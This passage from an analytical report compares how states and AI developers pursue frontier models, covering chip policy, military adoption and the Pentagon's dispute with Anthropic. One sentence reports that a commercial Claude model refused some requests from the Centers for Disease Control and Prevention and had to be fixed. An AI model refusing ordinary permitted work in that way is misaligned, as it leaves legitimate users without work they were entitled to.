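Chips offer a better test, because Chinese developers have too few of them. A government that cared about AGI above all would let its developers import every chip they could get. Beijing has instead limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, leaving about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. It accepted slower AI development in exchange for a stronger chip industry. Beijing may be planning for a long race in which it needs its own chips, but that would still mean it doesn't expect the next year or two to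 decide the race.

Beijing also lets developers publish the weights and methods of their best models. Rendall and colleagues point out that the secrecy typical of the nuclear arms race is missing, and conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The travel rules are a step towards more secrecy, but stopping researchers from flying abroad makes little sense while their employers are allowed to publish the results.

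Xi seems to seek prestige by spreading Chinese models rather than by being first. In July 2026, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their abilities, The Daily Jagran reports. Open-weight models serve that aim even when they are some months behind the frontier.

Overall, the evidence favours the view that Beijing's first priorities are wide use and self-reliance, and that it is keeping AGI as an option. This could change quickly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal did not recommend slowing down. Chinese developers also openly discuss self-improving models, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".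 If China's leaders come to believe that the first country to build such models would gain a lasting advantage, the threat motive would become much stronger.

### Smaller powers

Outside the United States and China, no country has a developer among the leaders, although several governments have tried to create one.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. That is roughly what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Europe also needs developers able to use these centres. The best-known European developer is Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023 by former researchers from DeepMind and Meta. France has a strong prestige motive and a long tradition of independence in defence, and it built its own nuclear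 weapons despite being allied with the United States. Mistral is still well behind the leading American and Chinese developers.

Britain let Google buy DeepMind, a leading AI developer based in London, in 2014, before governments saw frontier AI as a strategic matter. The British government now has a Sovereign AI unit that works like a venture capital firm. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Siyi Liu, 2026) describes one of the unit's investments, in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. This money supports a British speciality rather than a rival to Claude or GPT.

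Japan has the money and engineers to attempt a frontier model, but has put much of its effort into American ones. Its government is paying $500 million towards a joint $1 billion programme within the Genesis Mission in return for access to American data and technology, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. The Japanese company SoftBank has invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI. Japan made a similar choice when it relied on American protection instead of building its own nuclear weapons.

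South Korea also has an American ally but has tried harder. In August 2025, its government chose five teams to compete to build a national model, with a target of 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones. Fear of dependence explains this better than the threat from North Korea, which has no frontier model. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, as Siyi Liu recounts. The shutdown of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 may have a similar effect on other American allies.

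India has no treaty ally, a hostile neighbour with advanced AI, and a strong wish for national standing. In March 2024, its government approved a five-year AI programme of about $1.25 billion, a tiny fraction of what the leaders spend. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) groups India with South Korea and Singapore as "swing states" that gain influence by delaying commitments and working with both superpowers. For such a state, access to both American and Chinese models may be more useful than a weaker model of its own.

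The United Arab Emirates had money and ambition, and it briefly came fairly close to the frontier. In September 2023, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models. Despite its wealth, the country has not stayed near the frontier, and it has since concentrated on hosting huge data centres for American companies and investing in American model developers.

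Russia is the clearest case of a state with strong motives but no frontier model. In 2017, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", an early statement of the dominance doctrine. Russia has a hostile relationship with the country that leads in AI, and no ally whose models it can count on. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the technology company Yandex train Russian-language models, but neither is close to the leaders. Sanctions have cut Russia off from advanced chips, and many of its best programmers have left.

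| State | Threat | Access through an ally | What the government has committed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China close behind | not needed | over $5 billion for AI in science | first |
| China | United States ahead | none | 60 billion yuan AI fund and part of a larger technology fund | about five months behind |
| Russia | United States ahead | none | models from a state-controlled bank | no leading developer |
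| India | China ahead | none by treaty | about $1.25 billion over five years | no leading developer |
| South Korea | China; fear of dependence | United States | a contest to build a national model | no leading developer |
| Japan | China | United States | $500 million towards Genesis | no leading developer |
| European Union | Russia; fear of dependence | United States, for most members | about €30 billion for seven computing centres | no leading developer |
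| United Arab Emirates | Iran; mostly prestige | United States, as a partner | a state research institute and data centres | no leading developer |

### What motive adds to computing power and capital

The order of countries in the table fits both the political and the technology explanations. China, which is threatened and has no ally to rely on, is second, while protected states such as Japan are further behind, which is consistent with the political explanation. The order is also consistent with the technology explanation, because the United States has far more computing power than China, and all other countries combined have received less than a fifth of the capacity added since 2022.

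Russia and India have strong motives to build their own frontier models and no reliable ally, but they have few chips and little capital for AI. They should be ahead of Japan and South Korea if motive decides the order, but no closer to the frontier than those two if technology does. So far neither Russia nor India has come close to the frontier, which favours the technology explanation. The evidence is limited, because Japan has hardly tried and South Korea's programme is still young.

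Government priorities also did not reliably shorten the lag. China made AI a national priority in 2017, but its lag fell to months only after ChatGPT showed what was possible and private developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot entered. China's universities, power stations and industrial policy surely helped these companies. But Beijing supports all three whatever it thinks of AGI, so their contribution is little evidence of the effect of a particular motive.

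A political or military motive can still affect how fast a state develops frontier models by changing the inputs. A threatened government may pay for chips, ban a rival from buying them or refuse to import them. Comparing only states with equal computing power misses this effect, because these decisions have already changed how much computing power a state has. A better test is to ask how much each decision changed the inputs, and how much sooner or later a state developed its models as a result.

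The formula used earlier for the Chinese lag gives a rough answer for the H200s in Hong Kong. They would increase China's total computing power by 21 to 30%. If every developer got a proportional share, the Chinese lag would shrink by

ln 1.21 / ln 14 to ln 1.30 / ln 14 ≈ 0.07 to 0.10 years

or about a month. Beijing's wish for self-reliance has thus probably made its developers slightly slower, at least for now. A strong political motive does not always bring a state closer to the frontier.

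### What a determined government could change

A real Manhattan Project would pool a country's chips in one programme. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. By the same formula, a developer with all of these chips would be about six months ahead of OpenAI. But the companies could no longer serve their customers, so they would lose the revenue that helps fund the next chips.

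Pooling computing power could do more for China, which divides a smaller supply among many developers. Suppose its leading developer has 580,000 H100-equivalents, the amount that would explain a five-month lag. Combining all of China's 2 to 2.8 million would give that developer 3.4 to 4.8 times as much, enough to gain about six to seven months. In theory, this would close the gap with a single American company, provided that the Americans did not pool their own computing power too.

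In practice the gain would be smaller. China's government can't easily seize the chips that are smuggled or in rented foreign data centres. The country's chips also come from several manufacturers, so they would not work well as one machine. A state project might also suffer from the political interference that Hymans blames for slow nuclear programmes. Even so, a decision to pool chips would be the most important political warning sign, because it could change the order of developers within a year. As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has decided to do so.

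## Judging when a company's model becomes a state's capability

A government can get frontier AI without pooling its country's chips, by buying access to a company's models. But hosting the leading developer doesn't guarantee that access. Claude Fable 5.2 is the top-ranked model in December 2026, and the Pentagon has designated its American developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. In March, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

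### From a company's model to military use

To use a model, an armed force needs a contract with the developer, security clearance for the model, data for it to work on, and staff who know how to use it. The force also needs a doctrine, meaning an agreed way of planning and fighting that uses what the model can do.

The first two steps can take years. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also had to adapt its product, and made models called Claude Gov for national security users. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this.

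The next step is connecting the model to the state's data and staff. Claude ran in a Top Secret section of Amazon's cloud, and Pentagon staff accessed it through software from the data company Palantir, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

Doctrine can matter more than equipment. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) attributes Germany's large advantage to blitzkrieg, its new way of combining this equipment.

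These steps add to the lag between states:

state's lag = lag of its best developer + time its armed forces take to adopt the model

The difference in how quickly two states adopt models can be larger than the gap between their developers. The Pentagon and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give about three million staff more access to language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's AI platform on 31 August 2026, at least eight months later. Suppose adoption always took the United States eight months, while a rival whose developers were five months behind needed only two. The rival's forces would reach each new level seven months after American developers did, a month before American forces. Later models should arrive faster, because the platform and the clearances now exist.

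### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz explained the spread of military innovations with two variables. One is financial, mainly the cost of each unit and whether its technology is commercial or purely military. The other is organisational, since an innovation may force an armed service to change what it considers its main task, or may lower the status of the officers who run it.

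Expensive innovations spread slowly, and mostly to rich states. Innovations that require a lot of organisational change can also alter the ranking of military powers, because the leading military often has the most reason to resist change.

The aircraft carrier shows both effects. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and they overtook Britain.

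Few other countries followed. Carriers cost too much for most states, and launching aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very hard to learn. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Buying access to a frontier AI model costs a state far less than building one. The Pentagon's two-year contract with Anthropic is worth at most $200 million, less than 4% of what the company spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. Many states can afford a licence even though few can afford to stay at the frontier themselves. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their original bans on military use of their models, which lets smaller states license them.

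The amount of organisational change depends on the use. Applying Horowitz's two variables gives roughly these expectations:

| Military use of frontier AI | Cost to the armed forces | Organisational change | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents and other office work | Low: a licence, or chips to run open weights | Small | Fast, including to smaller states |
| Sorting intelligence and suggesting targets | Moderate: secure data centres and links to classified data | Moderate: analysts keep their jobs but work differently | Fairly fast among rich states |
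| Directing swarms of drones in battle | High: special software and large numbers of drones | Large: new specialities, and less status for pilots | Slow, and newcomers may overtake the leading military |

The United States has already resisted the most disruptive kind of change. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. The Navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed aircraft, but chose a drone that refuels piloted jets instead. Horowitz cites this as an example of bureaucratic politics holding back a new technology.

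### Does commercial development shrink the first mover's advantage?

Horowitz argued in 2018 that military AI would probably spread quickly if it grew out of commercial AI. Companies sell their products abroad, competitors copy them for profit, and governments can use whatever their own companies have learned. Railways spread this way in the 19th century. They let armies move much faster, but demand for shipping goods led many countries to build them, so no country could keep a military advantage in railways for long.

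He expected the opposite under certain conditions. The most important military uses might have no civilian counterpart, as with software that manages a whole battle. Military versions might need classified components or special protection against hacking and deception. Or computing might become so expensive that companies in most countries could not develop advanced models. In these cases, AI would spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the first mover would keep its advantage for longer.

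As of 2026, the commercial scenario describes the models themselves well. The Pentagon uses adapted versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and Chinese developers trail the American ones by about five months. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models cost less to convert to military use than older AI because they can switch between tasks easily. For example, a model that helps with medical diagnosis could also help treat battlefield wounded. The remaining costs include military research, testing, and making the model work with weapons and existing defence systems.

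Horowitz's condition that computing be expensive has also been met, but it limits who can train a frontier model more than who can use one. Even a state that no American company will serve can run an open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones if it has enough chips. A first mover's advantage from the model alone should therefore last only months. An advantage from classified data, special weapons or better doctrine could last much longer.

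Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and excluded artificial general intelligence from the article's scope. He did consider whether the first country to develop general intelligence could secure a permanent lead, and thought this unlikely.

### Ding on wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding argues that wide adoption of a general-purpose technology has mattered more to the rise of great powers than inventing it first. Such a technology improves many industries, but each industry needs people who can adapt the technology to its work. Training those people is therefore a large part of a country's advantage.

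ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* summarises one of Ding's cases. In the late 19th century, the United States trailed Germany in invention but trained more chemical engineers. These engineers applied European discoveries in many industries, which helped the United States overcome Germany's lead.

A general-purpose technology can also strengthen armed forces directly. Hickey cites work by Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe on how electrification made warships faster, improved their communications and helped them avoid detection.

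There are several objections to applying this argument to AI. The United States also had a larger population than Germany and more natural resources, so it is hard to tell how much the engineers contributed. Researchers also have only a few industrial revolutions to compare, the same problem they had with nuclear weapons.

Ding's cases also took decades. If progress speeds up as sharply as the dominance doctrine assumes, the first developer might gain a decisive lead before anyone can adopt its models widely. Users of a closed model can also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, whereas a country that adopted electricity could build its own power stations. This last objection is weaker for open-weight models.

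Ding's argument is therefore more convincing about economic strength over decades than about a military advantage over the next year. It means that the state with the first model may not benefit the most.

### Why commercial success may not carry over to war

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that AI's success in business predicts much about its performance in combat. Commercial AI benefits from plenty of data, many chances to practise, and laws that companies obey, whereas wars are rare, information in them is unreliable, and the enemy tries to break whatever works.

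His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the system's software because he thought nobody could make that software reliable. The programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but this war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

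Modern models weaken part of this argument. Parnas was writing about software that follows fixed rules, while a general-purpose model can often handle tasks it has seen few examples of. Testing is still a problem, but more so for some types of warfare than others. An attacker can rehearse against the same browser the target uses, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox, but nobody can rehearse a missile attack by a major power. Lindsay's argument should therefore apply less to computer attacks than to battle management.

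Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly where the work is orderly and follows set procedures. This prediction can be tested against the record of deployments.

### What armed forces had deployed by 2026

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's military and civilian staff that opened in December 2025. It offered Google's Gemini before adding ChatGPT and Grok in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Its versions of ChatGPT and Grok can handle sensitive but not classified information. The Pentagon recommends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use.

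By the end of August, more than 1.7 million of over three million staff had used the platform. This counts everyone who has ever opened it, so it doesn't measure regular use. In early July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had already reported nearly the same total.

Claude was much closer to combat. The Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. BGR reports that American forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for identifying targets, and American forces reportedly used it during strikes on Iran, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

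Other armed forces use AI in war, but the best-known systems aren't general-purpose models. The Belfer Center describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help select targets from satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications. Ukraine used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence when it retook the city of Kherson. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations, but that is research rather than a deployment.

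Most of this fits Lindsay's prediction. GenAI.mil is for office work, and even in the Maven Smart System, Claude's known tasks were analysis and planning. The operations in Venezuela and Iran show that commanders were willing to use a frontier model in war, but not how much it helped, because there is no public comparison with a similar operation that didn't use one.

### The trade-off between competence and control

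Relying on private developers gives a government better models but less say over them. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state can't maximise both. Strict control drives away or slows down the experts it needs, while independent experts may refuse to build what it wants or sell their work to its rivals.

In their theory, rapid technological change pushes governments towards competence, and strong geopolitical competition pushes them towards control. The two together produce four approaches, which they match to periods in the American development of autonomous weapons:

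| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Joint projects with companies (1990s) | Building expertise inside the government (mid to late 2010s) |
| Rapid technological change | Voluntary guidelines and few rules (2000s to mid-2010s) | Buying from companies under strict, enforced rules (early 2020s) |

Dissatisfaction with each approach led to the next. In the 2000s, for example, the US Army relied heavily on Boeing to develop networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army lacked the skills to supervise Boeing properly and eventually cancelled the programme.

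The periods fit the theory less neatly than they appear to in the table. Johansen and Kruck treat the late 2010s as a slower period, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off. But Google published the transformer, the basis of current language models, in 2017. The theory is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for dating each change of approach.

### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

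On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

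Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions it could carry out. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model". Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

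The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. But Anthropic could influence later versions through training, which became important in court.

The government had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them separately. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the first was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation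 Upheld* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. Until then, government contractors that use Claude risk breaching their contracts.

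### What a state loses by insisting on control

The dispute fits Johansen and Kruck's theory, since the Pentagon gained control over its contracts by giving up a leading model. But the size of that loss depends on how good the alternatives are, which their theory largely leaves out. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. OpenAI's best model is less than four points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, so the Pentagon can insist on its terms without falling far behind the frontier. A government with only one leading developer would be in a much weaker position.

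Changing supplier still takes time. BGR reports that Claude was the only model cleared for classified information when the dispute began, and the Pentagon planned to take six months to replace it. That is about as long as China's lag. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In August, it was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills.

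China's government has stronger legal powers over its developers. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request, so Beijing should find it easier to access a model a Chinese company has already built. But Johansen and Kruck expect Beijing to face the same trade-off, and their view is supported by the case of DeepSeek, which tried to train on Huawei chips, as officials had encouraged, and failed.

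## Testing the case-specific explanation: developers that rose or fell back

Google published the transformer design in June 2017. More than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had built on that design and which was the first chatbot with a mass audience. We can test whether the case-specific explanation accounts for such surprises by working out where each developer would have ranked based on its computing power, capital, staff and home government, then asking what its history adds to the explanation.

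### Allowing for hindsight

It is easy to find a story that fits once the result is known. Suppose 20 developers each make an unusual bet, and each bet has a 5% chance of paying off for reasons nobody can foresee. The chance that at least one pays off is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The winner's founder will look like a visionary, although the other 19 were just as bold.

A circumstance therefore counts only if people could have known about it before the developer rose or fell and it would have improved a forecast based on inputs. The table gives the input-based forecasts for six developers that surprised people and for Microsoft, which never reached the frontier. Home government matters mainly for DeepSeek and Moonshot, because American chip controls apply to them.

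| Developer and date | Computing power and capital | Staff | Forecast from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 | Its own AI chips; advertising profits | The transformer's inventors, and DeepMind | First |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Donations | A small group of well-known researchers | Well behind Google |
| xAI, July 2023 | No large cluster; a very rich founder | About a dozen researchers | Far behind |
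| Meta, early 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of chips; advertising profits | A large research laboratory | Among the first four |
| DeepSeek, May 2023 | About 10,000 chips; a hedge fund's money | Mostly recent graduates | A contender in China, well behind the United States |
| Moonshot, June 2026 | Many rented chips; investors' money | A start-up's team | More than five months behind |
| Microsoft, 2023 | One of the largest buyers of chips; software profits | A large research laboratory | Among the first four |

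### OpenAI's bet on scale

In 2017, DeepMind spent $442 million, while OpenAI, then a nonprofit, spent about $30 million, a quarter of it on cloud computing. Yet OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, seven months before DeepMind had a better model.

OpenAI had taken Google's design and made it much larger. Its first GPT model, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many.

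OpenAI pursued this plan openly. In March 2019, it set up a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In January 2020, OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and training compute grow. Anyone who took these announcements seriously could have ranked OpenAI higher before GPT-3 appeared.

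Liang Wenfeng, who later founded DeepSeek, thought GPT-3 had made the need for computing power clear. But he told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that when his hedge fund invested in a large cluster in 2021, most people still didn't understand why.

OpenAI's rise supports the case-specific explanation, but it also supports the technology explanation. OpenAI bet that computing power would decide who led, and started buying it before richer rivals saw the need. It made that bet because of the particular people involved, and the bet worked in large part because of the computing power.

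### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the public, partly because the company worried that mistakes would damage its reputation. Two of LaMDA's researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year, frustrated by Google's caution. LaMDA made headlines in June 2022 when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient.

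By mid-2022, an observer could have known that Google had a capable chatbot and was holding it back. That was a good reason to expect another company to reach the mass market first, though not to expect OpenAI in particular. Google's caution therefore passes the test as an explanation of who released a chatbot first.

It doesn't explain what happened next. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 but didn't offer a model comparable to GPT-4 until February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release. Until April 2023, Google had divided its AI researchers between two competing groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The division may have slowed Google down, but Brain had produced the transformer and DeepMind had quickly matched GPT-3 under the same arrangement, so nobody could have inferred an 11-month lag from the division.

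### DeepSeek's early chips

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying computing power long before it planned to sell a language model. Its first large cluster had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. The second had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. According to Fortune (2025), Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the American export controls, and acquaintances saw this as a quirky hobby.

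The October 2022 controls then made such chips much harder for Chinese companies to get. High-Flyer had been lucky, since Liang told 于 that he had bought the chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. But its advantage was visible by May 2023, when 于 published the interview. At most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 of these chips, and High-Flyer was one of them. 于 even suggested that, judged by computing power alone, High-Flyer could have trained a model like ChatGPT before China's big technology companies did.

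This was 20 months before R1, so the case passes, with a qualification. The chips made DeepSeek one of about five contenders, including far larger companies such as Baidu. The interview gave some reasons to favour DeepSeek over the others, though many founders say similar things. Liang wanted to do research rather than build applications, and High-Flyer's money meant he didn't depend on venture capitalists, who wanted faster returns. He also said that innovation needs as little management as possible, which resembles the independence that Hymans credits for the early nuclear programmes. In November 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch", but DeepSeek had already previewed R1 by then.

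The A100s did not train R1 itself, which used H800s. They mattered because they gave the team years of practice. Allen, who testified to Congress about DeepSeek, traces some of its efficient methods to High-Flyer's earlier work on machine learning. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could supply that in

2,788,000 / (10,000 × 24) ≈ 12 days

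This covers only the reported training, not the research and failed experiments that came before it. Allen rejects the conclusion that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

DeepSeek may also have had more chips than it disclosed. ThePrint reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s but offered no evidence. If he was right, DeepSeek's success would owe more to its inputs and less to its history.

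### xAI's fast start and idle chips

Elon Musk's xAI was founded in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. By September 2024, it had 100,000 H100s in Colossus, a data centre in Memphis. Fortune (2024) reported that no other single AI cluster had as many. According to NVIDIA (2024), xAI and Nvidia built the facility in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

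xAI's Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, two years after the company was founded. It had used more training compute than any other model whose compute is known. Once xAI's Colossus cluster was running, the technology explanation predicted the company's arrival at the frontier well.

How xAI got so much computing power so quickly still needs explaining. It was public knowledge in 2023 that Musk had money and experience building factories, but also that he often missed his own deadlines. His history therefore supported a forecast of either a fast or a slow buildup.

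xAI then struggled to use what it had built. Colossus used less than half of its capacity during 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had trouble connecting the original site, Colossus 1, to its other data centres because of delays in moving data and mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. That May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported. xAI kept training on a separate site, Colossus 2.

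If xAI left half its computing power idle throughout 2025, the lag formula used earlier implies that this cost it about three months.

By late May, an observer had good reason to expect further decline. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left since February, and Musk had said he was rebuilding the company from its foundations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). But at the start of September, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. The decline seemed to come later. On 10 November, Musk said his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

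xAI's case fails the test. Its rise followed its computing power, and the warning signs of May gave the wrong forecast for September.

### Meta's lost year

Meta led in open-weight models from 2023 with its Llama series, and Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. VentureBeat describes mixed reviews followed by admissions of gaming benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive at the time denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained the model on test questions.

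Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then rebuilt the company's AI division. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, largely to hire Alexandr Wang and some of his staff, and offered leading researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first release since Llama 4 and its first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It trailed two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks.

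Meta recovered within five months. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked behind only two of Anthropic's models on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the rebuilt index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so Meta is probably fourth as of December.

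Fourth place is about what Meta's inputs would have predicted, so the lost year needs a special explanation but the recovery doesn't. One possible warning sign was that most of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta by early 2025. But several of them had left before Llama 3.1, including two who co-founded Mistral AI in 2023, and anyone who forecast a slump from their departure would have been wrong in 2024.

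Meta's slump therefore fails the test. People who treated it as permanent were also mistaken. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys* says Meta was not considered a true contender until a few months before Muse Wonder.

### Moonshot's brief third place

Yang Zhilin, who had co-written two influential papers on language models, founded Moonshot in March 2023. When the company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the top three models came from three developers and were within three points of one another. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth.

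The index ranks models, and one developer can hold several places, so Moonshot's fall looks larger than it was. According to The Korea Times, the newer models ahead of K3 in September came from four developers. If no other developer was ahead, Moonshot fell only from third to fifth among developers. K3 also ranked high in July partly because of timing. It would have entered in ninth place if Moonshot had launched it two months later.

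Moonshot's limited computing capacity and revenue made K3 likely to fall back. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after the launch because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity, NDTV reports. In June, its revenue was running at about $300 million a year, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, so American rivals could afford to release new models more often.

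It is harder to explain why K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier with so little computing power. Distillation, rented chips and good methods probably all contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. There was some warning, since Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 had already beaten Meta's Muse Spark on most benchmarks. But Kan and colleagues, who reported that result, wrote a week before K3's launch that Chinese developers had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier. The case-specific explanation fails the test for Moonshot, because even well-informed observers did not identify what would set the company apart.

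### Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

Mistral AI is a funded developer that never reached the frontier. Raschka reports that its Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Mistral has far less money and computing power than the leaders, so the technology explanation already accounts for its position. Microsoft is a better test of the case-specific explanation because it had more than enough of both.

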